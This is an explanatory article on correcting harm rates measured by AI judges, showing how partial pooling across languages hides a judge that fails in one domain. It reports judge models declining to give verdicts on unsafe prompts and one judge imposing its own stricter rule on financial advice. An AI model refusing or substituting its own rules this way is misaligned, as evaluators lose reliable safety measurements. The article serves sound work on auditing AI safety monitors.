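# Understated harm rates when a domain where the AI judge fails is pooled with domains where it works

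## How a judge's harm rate is corrected, and why accuracy is pooled across domains

Developers and auditors of language models often want to know what share of a model's responses is harmful. People can read only a small part of those responses, so evaluators commonly use an AI judge, a second language model that labels each response harmful or safe. To correct for the judge's mistakes, evaluators estimate how often it errs by having people label a small sample of the same responses. When the evaluation covers several domains, such as different languages, computer code or one kind of slang, each domain has few human labels. Analysts can then use partial pooling, which estimates the judge's accuracy in one domain partly from its accuracy in the others. But if the judge works well in most domains and fails in one, pooling raises the accuracy estimate for the failing domain, and the corrected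 harm rate there comes out too low.

In the position paper *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, note that such estimates feed directly into release decisions.

### From flag rate to harm rate

The harm rate, π, is the true share of responses in a domain that are harmful. The flag rate, p, is the share that the judge labels harmful. The two are related through the judge's sensitivity (Se), the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its specificity (Sp), the probability that it passes a safe one. Harmful is the "positive" class, as disease is in medical testing.

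Every flagged response is either a harmful one that the judge caught or a safe one that it flagged by mistake. Harmful responses make up a share π of the total and the judge flags a fraction Se of them, which contributes π·Se to the flag rate. Safe responses make up the remaining 1 − π, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

Gathering the terms in π turns this into p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1), and solving for π gives

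π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of tests that come back positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a formula for adjusting it.

If 1,000 responses have a harm rate of 10%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses and 18 of the 900 safe ones, so the flag rate is 10.8%. An evaluator who knows only the flag rate and the two accuracy figures can recover the true harm rate by computing (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.088 / 0.88 = 10%.

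The raw figure was nearly right here partly by luck. The judge missed 10 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 18 safe ones, and the two kinds of mistake mostly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the 1978 correction to AI judges and derives the true harm rate at which the mistakes cancel exactly, which is 16.7% for the judge in the example. The raw figure is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. At a true harm rate of 40%, for example, the same judge flags only 37.2% of responses. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw figure almost never contained the true value, except by luck at a few harm rates, while the interval around the corrected figure contained it about 95% of the time.

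Lee and colleagues study whether answers are correct, and they treat "correct" as the positive class. If "safe" stands in for "correct", their sensitivity is the specificity defined above, and their specificity is the sensitivity, because swapping the classes swaps the two figures, as Collot and colleagues point out. Putting the example's two accuracy figures into the formula the wrong way round would wrongly correct the flag rate of 10.8% to a harm rate of 0.9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) follows the convention used here, with failure as the positive class, and has a false positive rate where the formula above has 1 − Sp.

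### What a weak judge and scarce labels cost

The denominator of the estimator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Collot and colleagues show that J is also the slope of the flag rate against the true harm rate, so any change in the true harm rate changes the flag rate by J times as much. If one model's true harm rate is five points higher than another's, their flag rates differ by 4.4 points under a judge with J = 0.88, but by only one point under a judge with J = 0.2.

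Dividing by J restores the gap to its true size, but it also enlarges every error by the same factor. A one-point error in the flag rate becomes 1.1 points at J = 0.88 and five points at J = 0.2. At J = 0 the judge flags harmful and safe responses equally often, so the flag rate holds no information about harm and the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* treats this failure in the medical setting. The estimate can also fall outside the possible range. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) note in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* that it turns negative whenever the flag rate falls below 1 − Sp, which happens easily when harm is rare.

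Real judges often have a J well below 0.88. Collot and colleagues report two judges of safety violations with J of 0.61 and 0.49, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of ways to calibrate judges, includes a judge with J of about 0.44.

The accuracy figures are themselves estimates, and the formula magnifies their errors too. Calibration labels are human labels on responses that the judge has also labelled. Suppose an evaluator has m₁ of them on harmful responses and m₀ on safe ones, plus n further responses with only the judge's label. In the present notation, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive for the corrected harm rate is approximately

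[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

All three terms are divided by J squared. The first approaches zero as n grows, and n can be very large because judge labels are cheap. The other two shrink only when people label more responses.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimator with prediction-powered inference. That method takes the flag rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's labels exceeded the human ones on the calibration sample. It does not divide by J. The standard errors below, in percentage points, come from the variance formulas in the two papers and assume a true harm rate of 10%, 100 calibration labels on randomly chosen responses and unlimited judge labels.

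| Method | Se = 0.90, Sp = 0.98 (J = 0.88) | Se = Sp = 0.60 (J = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 | 24.5 |

With a good judge, the correction gives a better estimate than counting the harmful responses among the 100 that people read, but with a poor one the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. This comparison relies on large-sample approximations, which are a bit optimistic with so few labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. They also labelled a random tenth of the real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were between 0.76 and 0.96 wide on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.27 to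 0.30 for the best alternatives. Lee and colleagues, who favour Rogan–Gladen, concede that none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Sensitivity is usually harder to estimate than specificity, because only harmful responses count towards it. At a harm rate of 10%, labelling 100 random responses yields about 10 harmful ones. If the judge flags nine of those 10, its estimated sensitivity is 0.90, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.60 to 0.98. Collot and colleagues had 1,000 human labels for their safety judges, a large set by most standards, but only 83 of them (8.3%) were violations. They note that rare behaviours are costly to collect. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, one trusted label costs about 16 times as much as one judge score.

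An evaluator can improve on random sampling by using Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between harmful and safe responses. For the judge in the example, the rule gives between three and four safe responses for every harmful one, whereas random sampling at a 10% harm rate gives nine. However, finding each extra harmful response means reading about ten responses. Searching only the responses that the judge flagged would be quicker, but it would ruin the sensitivity estimate by leaving out the harmful responses that the judge passed.

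### Separate, common and partially pooled accuracy

These problems get worse when the evaluation spans many domains. Labeling 100 random responses in each of ten domains takes 1,000 labels but yields only about ten harmful responses per domain. With 30 labels per domain, there are only about three, and with three the estimated sensitivity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

An analyst can estimate Se and Sp separately in every domain. This requires no assumptions about how the domains resemble one another, but the estimates are very noisy. At the other extreme, the analyst can pool all the labels and use one Se and one Sp for every domain. In the ten-domain case, the pooled sensitivity estimate is based on about 100 harmful responses, and for a sensitivity of 0.90 the standard error drops from 9.5 percentage points to 3.

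Evaluators already make the common-accuracy assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether two review comments make a similar point. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, 70 of them similar, the judge had Se = 0.871 and Sp = 0.968. The paper applies these two values to 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs match comments from two human reviewers, and the calibration set had no pairs of that kind. The paper describes the transfer of error rates to them as "a plausible but untested assumption" in its appendix.

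A judge's accuracy figures can carry over from one dataset to another even when the harm rate differs. Sensitivity describes only harmful responses and specificity only safe ones, so neither has to change when the mix of the two changes. Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation that held the true harm rate at 50% in the test data and varied it between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Prediction-powered inference became biased and Rogan–Gladen did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports the same result against its own preferred method, whose bias reached 14 points in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's stayed below one point. This is why Rogan–Gladen is still used even though it is noisier. It also makes sharing accuracy figures across domains look reasonable, because a harm rate of 2% in one language and 20% in another is no obstacle in itself.

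What the argument needs is that the judge treats a harmful response the same way in both places. Lee and colleagues defend this on the ground that evaluators use the same judge and the same prompt for the calibration data and the test data. That seems a weak defence when the two come from different domains. An identical judge with an identical prompt may read English well and another language badly, and its error rates then differ although nothing about the judge has changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against reusing calibration without checking, and found one judge's J to be 0.64 on a model's mathematics answers and 0.18 on the same model's biology answers. (The judge was marking correctness, not harm.)

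Partial pooling estimates each domain's accuracy as a compromise between the accuracy measured on that domain's own labels and the average over all domains. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage, and say that a domain with few labels "borrows strength" from the others. An estimate moves closer to the average when the domain has fewer labels and when the domains seem to differ less.

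The usual model works on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability x is log(x / (1 − x)). It is 0 at x = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.90 and about 3.9 at 0.98, and it has no upper or lower limit, so an analyst can put a normal distribution on it without ever predicting a sensitivity above 1. For domain d the model is

logit(Se_d) ∼ Normal(μ, τ²),

with the same form, and its own mean and spread, for specificity. Here μ is the average log-odds over domains and τ is the between-domain spread, the standard deviation of the domains' true values around that average. The distribution as a whole goes by the name of random effects distribution. To use it is to treat the domains as exchangeable, meaning that each one's accuracy counts as a draw from the same distribution and nothing known in advance marks any of them out.

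Gelman and Carpenter describe this model for medical tests, with studies in place of domains. In their figures, if a typical sensitivity is 0.8 and τ is 1, sensitivities within one standard deviation range from 0.60 to 0.92. If τ is 0.3 and the average is slightly higher, the range is 0.78 to 0.87. Setting τ to zero gives every domain the same accuracy, and as τ grows without limit, the analysis approaches separate estimates for each domain.

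Usually τ has to be estimated from the data, and a handful of domains gives a poor estimate. Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed a disputed survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) had tested positive. There were thirteen earlier studies of the test's specificity but only three of its sensitivity. With a weak prior (what the analyst assumes before seeing the data) on the spread between studies, the 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 16%. The upper limit was ten times the positive rate because three studies were too few to rule out a large spread in sensitivity, and therefore a test that missed most infections. When Gelman and Carpenter assumed in advance that sensitivity varies little between studies, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

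Both intervals use the same data. The added precision came from assuming that the sensitivities were similar. Gelman and Carpenter considered this reasonable for versions of one antibody test, but the assumption needs separate evidence for an AI judge working across languages, code and slang.

### Pooling models for AI judges

Two recent papers propose partial pooling for AI judges, but neither pools sensitivity and specificity by domain. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, pools across graders. Its model gives each grader, human or AI, a tendency to score high or low on a ten-point scale. The human graders' tendencies come from one normal distribution and the AI graders' from another. The paper recommends this approach when some graders have scored few items, and adds that it helps expose an unusually lenient or strict grader. However,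 the model pools leniency, and a judge that is neither lenient nor strict on average can still fail to tell harmful responses from safe ones. All the paper's examples use simulated data.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, comes closer to the case of domains. He corrects scores on a scale from 1 to 5 by fitting a straight line from the judge's score to the human one, with an intercept α for leniency, a slope β for how closely the judge follows human quality, and a residual spread. Each rubric (set of marking criteria) has its own line, and the model draws the intercepts and slopes from normal distributions shared by all rubrics. Morandi writes that five human-scored items from one rubric alone leave its slope essentially unconstrained, but that with the shared distribution, even a rubric with five can draw on information from the others. This makes partial pooling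 attractive, but his experiments do not test it, because they use a single rubric. They also use a synthetic judge and GPT-4 scores in place of human ones.

Morandi also proposes using β as a warning sign. If the estimate for a rubric falls below about 0.3, the judge's scores have practically no relation to human opinion on that rubric, and he advises investigating the judge's prompt instead of correcting the scores. This is sound advice where a rubric has plenty of human scores, because β does for scores roughly what J does for harm labels. With only five human scores, the estimate of β may come largely from the other rubrics, where the judge works, so it could stay above the threshold even on the one rubric where the judge fails.

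## Where AI judges break down in a single domain

The danger in pooling depends on whether real judges are much less accurate in some domains than in others. If a judge were poor everywhere, the analyst would notice the poor average. A judge's sensitivity in each domain would be the most useful evidence, but few studies report it. Most report how often the judge agrees with people, which can stay high even when sensitivity drops sharply.

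If 10% of the responses in a language are harmful and the judge labels every response safe, it agrees with the human labels on 90% of responses, but its sensitivity is zero. Averaging over languages can also hide a failure. An average agreement of 94% over eight languages could mean 94% in each, or 97% in seven and 73% in the eighth.

*RTP-LX*, by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, tested ten language models from spring 2024 on about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages. Llama Guard, a harmful-content classifier, matched the human labels more often than any other model. But it came almost last on Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model that keeps giving the most common label can often match the human labels even if it is poor at telling cases apart.

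### Agreement across languages

The most even results come from South Asian languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 languages and had GPT-4o sort the 60,000 responses into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then checked 3,000 of them. The judge's agreement with the annotators ranged from a κ of 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.67, so the judge came close to human-level agreement.

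Even the small differences between the languages may be due to chance. Each language had about 250 checked responses, and with samples of that size, chance alone would give the κ values a standard deviation of about 0.04. The 12 published values have a standard deviation of 0.03, so they give no reason to think that GPT-4o was worse in Nepali than in Hindi.

However, κ doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms. In a further sample of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri counted 33 harmful responses GPT-4o labelled safe and 15 harmless ones it labelled unsafe. They don't report the judge's sensitivity, but a rough estimate is possible. If the judge labelled the same share of this sample unsafe as of all the responses (18.7%), it flagged about 75 responses, 60 of them correctly, and missed 33. Its sensitivity would then be about 0.65 and its specificity about 0.95. A judge with a respectable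 κ can therefore miss about a third of harmful responses. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri write that the judge missed harmful responses in lower-resource languages (those with little text available for training), but they give no counts by language.

A judge can also fail by giving no verdict. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote safe and unsafe prompts for ten African languages and needed an AI judge to assess models' responses. They tried three recent models as judges and retried each blocked judgment up to three times. The table gives the share of judgments that still had no verdict.

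| Judge | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 refused too often to overlook, and the team stopped testing it early to save money. Gemini 3.8 Flash is more worrying for a pooled analysis because a trial in English would have revealed few problems. If an evaluator's software treats a missing verdict as "not harmful", this judge's sensitivity in the African languages cannot be much above 0.64, however good its other verdicts are. This limit is approximate because the labels describe the prompts, and a model can respond harmlessly to an unsafe prompt. The 36.3% combines ten languages, so the share in some of them could be considerably higher.

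In the same table, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a verdict. Azime and colleagues showed its labels to native speakers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, who accepted between 87% and 96% of them. A current judge can evidently do well in languages with little training data. But the check covered only three of the ten languages, and asking people whether they accept a label is an easier test than having them label the responses independently.

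The responses also differ by language. In the African languages, Azime and colleagues found many responses that gave no harmful help only because they were incoherent, incomplete or irrelevant. A judge tuned on fluent English responses will have been trained on few like these.

### The same content in 23 languages

To rule out differences in content, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used instruction-response pairs that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Four prompted judges and four reward models (models trained to score responses) scored the pairs. Scores were higher in languages with less web text. The prompted judges' average scores differed across languages by about half a point on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

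A half-point difference matters when an evaluator accepts every response above a fixed score. With the same cut-off for all languages, one reward model accepted 23% of the safety responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. The content was the same, so the true harm rate was too, and by the formula for the flag rate, only a difference in sensitivity or specificity can explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues don't report sensitivity and specificity separately, but a judge that is more lenient on all responses will miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms.

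The usual test of reward models would not have revealed this. It checks whether the model scores the better of two responses higher, which the same reward model did 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One test question was why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model gave a higher score to the response that challenged the premise than to the one that accepted it, but the response that accepted it scored below the cut-off in English and above it in Ukrainian.

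Larger general-purpose models also showed the pattern. On the safety items, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 33 points for Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that models score more leniently in languages they handle less well because they are less certain about the text. Scores did rise with uncertainty, but language still made a difference after the researchers controlled for it, so uncertainty explains at most part of the leniency.

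Some researchers use several judges instead of one. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), for example, labels responses in eight languages by the majority vote of three judges. Voting helps when judges make their mistakes independently, but it doesn't correct leniency that all the judges share. Nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' eight evaluators were especially generous to Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, though by different amounts.

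### Sensitivity by language

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) has the closest measurements to what a pooled model needs. Two of its three authors work for a company that builds systems for detecting harmful messages. The paper tests guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on hate speech in 11 languages. Native-speaking experts had written or checked the test cases. The harmful ones, about 140 per language, are hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones only resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

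Sabadin and colleagues report the share of hate each model missed and the share of harmless cases it flagged. Sensitivity (Se) and Youden's J can be calculated from these two rates.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B: Se | J | Qwen3Guard 8B: Se | J | PolyGuard: Se | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
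| Dutch | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Italian | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| French | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Portuguese | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Polish | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Mandarin | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Arabic | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
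| Hindi in Latin script | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The larger Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, caught between 76% and 91% of the hateful statements in each of nine languages. But it caught only 37% in Arabic and 23% in Hindi written in Latin letters, and in both it barely distinguished hateful cases from harmless ones.

Even if a model served every language equally well, chance would produce some gap between the best and worst results. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations of ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%, that gap averaged 9.2 points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. The larger Qwen3Guard's sensitivity differs by 68 points between English and romanised Hindi, which is too much to be explained by chance.

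The cases were clear enough for native speakers to classify most of them correctly. When the speakers labelled them individually, the average of their sensitivity and specificity was 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, equivalent to a J of 0.72 and 0.84.

In romanised Hindi, PolyGuard flagged 60% of the hateful cases (a sensitivity of 0.60) and 57% of the harmless ones, so its flags carried almost no information about whether a case was hateful. In the other languages, it caught nearly all the hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless cases.

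The gap widened with model size. The large Qwen3Guard was more sensitive than the small one in all nine of the better-served languages, but less sensitive in Arabic and romanised Hindi. An evaluator who switches to a stronger judge and rechecks it only in English could therefore make an existing failure worse without noticing. Official support for a language does not prevent the failure either. PolyGuard's 17 training languages include both Arabic and Hindi, and Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages.

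These figures should not go straight into a harm-rate calculation. The guard models normally judge requests to a chatbot, but Sabadin and colleagues gave them hateful statements as if a user had typed them. The harmless cases were deliberately hard, so specificity would probably be higher on ordinary responses. All three guard models in the table are built on Qwen models, so a single weakness in that family could explain all three failures. An older toxicity classifier from a different family was not especially weak on romanised Hindi, where it caught 81% of the hate, but it was close to chance at telling hateful from harmless cases in every language.

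A single language may be too broad to treat as one domain. In *IndicSafe*, which used prompts in native scripts, Hindi had the highest agreement of the 12 languages. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, where Hindi was written in Latin letters, all three guard models had their lowest sensitivity on Hindi. The judges and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the script. Still, an evaluator who treats Hindi as one domain could calibrate the judge on one script and apply the result to the other.

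### Slang, implied harm and harm categories

A judge that doesn't know a community's slang may flag harmless speech or miss a harmful meaning behind ordinary words. There is good evidence for false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues' harmless English cases include slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in solidarity or affection, and the small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of these. They also cite a 2021 test in which four earlier systems classified only about 18% to 40% of such cases correctly, but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. In-group usage evidently misled those systems, since strong language alone did not.

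The hateful statements in the table above are the nearest test of whether judges can detect harmful meanings in ordinary words, since none contains a slur, profanity or an explicit insult. But they are plainly hateful to a native speaker, whereas a dog whistle (a phrase with a hidden meaning for insiders) may not be. Judges probably do worse on dog whistles and new euphemisms, but none of these studies measures that. None of them tests a judge on insecure or malicious code either, and good results on hate speech are weak evidence that a judge can spot a security flaw.

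The models that De Wynter and colleagues tested detected insults, violence and sexual content well but often missed microaggressions, bias and attacks on a person's identity. Human annotators agreed about equally well on all these types, so the difference comes from the models, not from vague categories. The difference between languages was smaller, with agreement falling by up to about 10% from high-resource to low-resource languages. Those models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges. GPT-4o's results in *IndicSafe* varied less by category, from a κ of 0.56 on deliberately ambiguous prompts to 0.71 on harmful instructions.

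Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) made a newer comparison of categories in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They asked six judges whether responses were safe, first in English and then in five translations. One set of responses dealt with obvious dangers such as violence, and the other with automated decisions and with advice in regulated fields such as finance. They measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed across the six versions using Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like κ. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for the obvious dangers. For advice and automated decisions, it ranged from only 0.09 to 0.58 among the five judges for which they could calculate it.

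Raw agreement was again misleading. The judge with the alpha of 0.09, Command-A, had given matching labels across languages 98.7% of the time, because it gave nearly every response the same label. GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent because it gave every response in this set the same verdict. That verdict must have been "safe", since Vishnubhotla and colleagues single out another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, for calling most of these responses unsafe. (GPT-4o-mini had also written the responses.)

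Haiku explained that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields at all. The study had no human labels, so there is no way to tell which judge was right. GPT-4o-mini would have a sensitivity of zero on these responses if human labellers labelled them as Haiku did, and Haiku would have a very low specificity if they labelled them as GPT-4o-mini did. A judge can therefore fail in one category without misreading any response, because it applies a different rule from the people whose labels define harm.

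### School subjects

Fiedler found that J was lower in biology than in mathematics for more than one of the judges that marked answers for correctness. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Mistral Large had a J of 0.397 in mathematics and 0.094 in biology when it marked answers from a small model, Gemma 3 12B. The 95% interval for biology runs from −0.056 to 0.247, so the judge may have done no better than chance there.

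Mistral Large fails on Gemma 3's biology answers but not on those of another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where its J was 0.382, about as high as on Gemma 3's mathematics answers. Gemma 4 31B had a J of only 0.18 on Gemma 3's biology answers but 0.528 on Qwen's. Favouritism towards a related model can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large comes from a different developer. Whatever the cause, these judges fail on one model's biology answers rather than on biology as a whole, so an analyst who groups answers by subject alone would average the failure with a case in which the judge works.

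When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using error rates measured on only one of them, the better model appeared clearly worse in one case.

The comparison with harm is limited, because a judge has to know some biology to mark a biology answer, while people can recognise many harmful responses without special knowledge. Dangerous technical advice is an exception, so the comparison may hold better there. Fiedler also chose mathematics as an example of a fairly good case and biology as an example of a bad one. He reports that other subjects show similar patterns with more mixed severity, so biology should not count as typical.

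### A bell curve or a cluster with stragglers

Some of these measurements give no reason to doubt the normal distribution that the standard pooling model assumes. The κ values in *IndicSafe* are so close together that almost any narrow distribution would fit them. In Zhou and colleagues' data, leniency increases more or less steadily as web text becomes scarcer, with no sudden change at any one language. The small Qwen3Guard's sensitivity also declines fairly gradually from 0.85 in English to 0.50 in Arabic, but is well below that, at 0.28, in romanised Hindi.

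The larger Qwen3Guard, by contrast, has much lower sensitivity in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in the nine better-served languages. On the log-odds scale, its sensitivities in those nine languages have a mean of 1.90, equivalent to a sensitivity of 0.87, and a standard deviation of 0.40. Arabic is about six standard deviations below that mean and romanised Hindi nearly eight. A normal distribution fitted to the nine languages would produce a value as low as Arabic's less than once in a billion draws.

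Fitting a normal distribution to all 11 languages at once makes the two failures harder to spot, because they lower the average to 1.40 and triple the standard deviation to 1.19. Arabic is then only 1.6 standard deviations below the average and romanised Hindi 2.2, so neither would attract much attention. The poor fit is visible in the other nine languages, which all lie within one standard deviation of the average, where a normal distribution would typically have only about two-thirds of its values.

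Eleven languages are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, and the results cover only one type of harm and one family of models. They do show that most languages can cluster together while a few lag behind. An evaluator might have set romanised Hindi apart in advance because of its unusual script, but would have had no obvious reason to do the same for Arabic, a major language in its usual script and one of PolyGuard's training languages.

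## How partial pooling raises the failing domain's estimated sensitivity

The larger Qwen3Guard's failures in Arabic and romanised Hindi are obvious with about 140 harmful test cases per language, but evaluators rarely have that many. If they have ten labelled harmful responses in a language and use partial pooling to compensate, it can remove most of the gap in estimated sensitivity between a failing language and the others.

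### The shrinkage formula

Let θ be the log-odds of the judge's true sensitivity in one domain. If the judge caught c of the labelled harmful responses there and missed m, the domain's own estimate of θ is y = log(c/m), and its sampling variance is approximately s² = 1/c + 1/m. In the pooling model, θ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Suppose for now that the analyst knows μ and τ.

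A good estimate of θ should be close to y, because the domain's labels point there, and also close to μ, because most domains lie near it. Under the model, the most probable θ is the one that minimises

(y − θ)²/s² + (θ − μ)²/τ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

estimate = μ + w(y − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The pooled estimate lies a fraction w of the way from μ to y. The weight w is near 1 when the domain has many labels, which make s² small, and near 0 when it has few. The variance of the pooled estimate is w·s², which is always smaller than s².

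The weight w does not depend on the distance between y and μ. For a given s², pooling shrinks that distance by the same fraction in every domain, so it moves a domain 3 units below the average ten times as far as one 0.3 units below. The variance does not depend on the distance either, so the pooled interval is just as narrow when the domain's own estimate is far from those of the other domains as when it is close to them.

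### One failing domain among ten

Suppose an evaluation covers ten domains. In nine of them the judge's sensitivity is close to 0.90, so μ = 2.197, and it varies between them with τ = 0.4, the spread of the larger Qwen3Guard across its nine better-served languages. In the tenth domain the true sensitivity is 0.30. People have confirmed ten harmful responses there, and the judge caught three of them. The case is invented, but 0.30 lies between the sensitivities that Sabadin and colleagues measured for the same Qwen3Guard model in Arabic (0.37) and romanised Hindi (0.23).

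The tenth domain's own estimate is y = log(3/7) = −0.847, with s² = 1/3 + 1/7 = 0.476. Therefore

w = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.476) = 0.25,

and the pooled estimate is 2.197 + 0.25 × (−0.847 − 2.197) = 1.43 on the log-odds scale. Converted back, that is a sensitivity of 0.81. The 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.89 and excludes the true value of 0.30 by a wide margin. It does not even overlap with the Wilson interval from the domain's own ten labels, which is 0.11 to 0.60.

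The judge caught exactly the share of harmful responses that its true sensitivity predicts, so the error comes entirely from the pooling. With τ at 0.4, the assumption about the other domains has about the same effect as adding 69 labelled harmful responses from the tenth domain, 62 of them caught. Combined with the three real catches out of ten, that gives 65 out of 79, or 0.82, which is close to the pooled estimate.

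The calculation uses a normal approximation and holds μ and τ fixed. Using exact binomial probabilities lowers the estimate only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. The approximation is less reliable when the judge catches almost nothing. With one catch out of ten, it gives a sensitivity of 0.84, higher than with three catches, because s² increases near the ends of the scale. The exact calculation gives 0.76. With no catches, log(c/m) has no finite value, so the analyst has to use the exact calculation, which still gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.74 even though the judge missed all ten harmful responses.

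### Why the pull is strongest where labels are fewest

More labels reduce the error, but slowly. In the table, the judge catches 30% of a larger sample, and everything else in the example stays the same.

| Harmful responses labelled in the tenth domain | w | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
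| 300 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

The interval in the last row still excludes the true value of 0.30. At a harm rate of 10%, an evaluator sampling at random would have to read about 3,000 responses from this domain to find 300 harmful ones, and an evaluator able to read that many would have little reason to pool.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows the same uneven pull in real data from blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, on 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest measured rate was 29% above the rate expected from that city's age distribution, but the city's sample was small and its standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its excess to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The city in second place, 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 percentage points,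 kept an excess of 19% and moved into first place.

That is sensible if small samples are the only reason the first city looked extreme. Efron and Morris say that under their model this is the main explanation for the extreme rates in such cities. But a small sample leaves open whether a city was ordinary, and the model resolves that uncertainty by moving the city's estimate toward the average.

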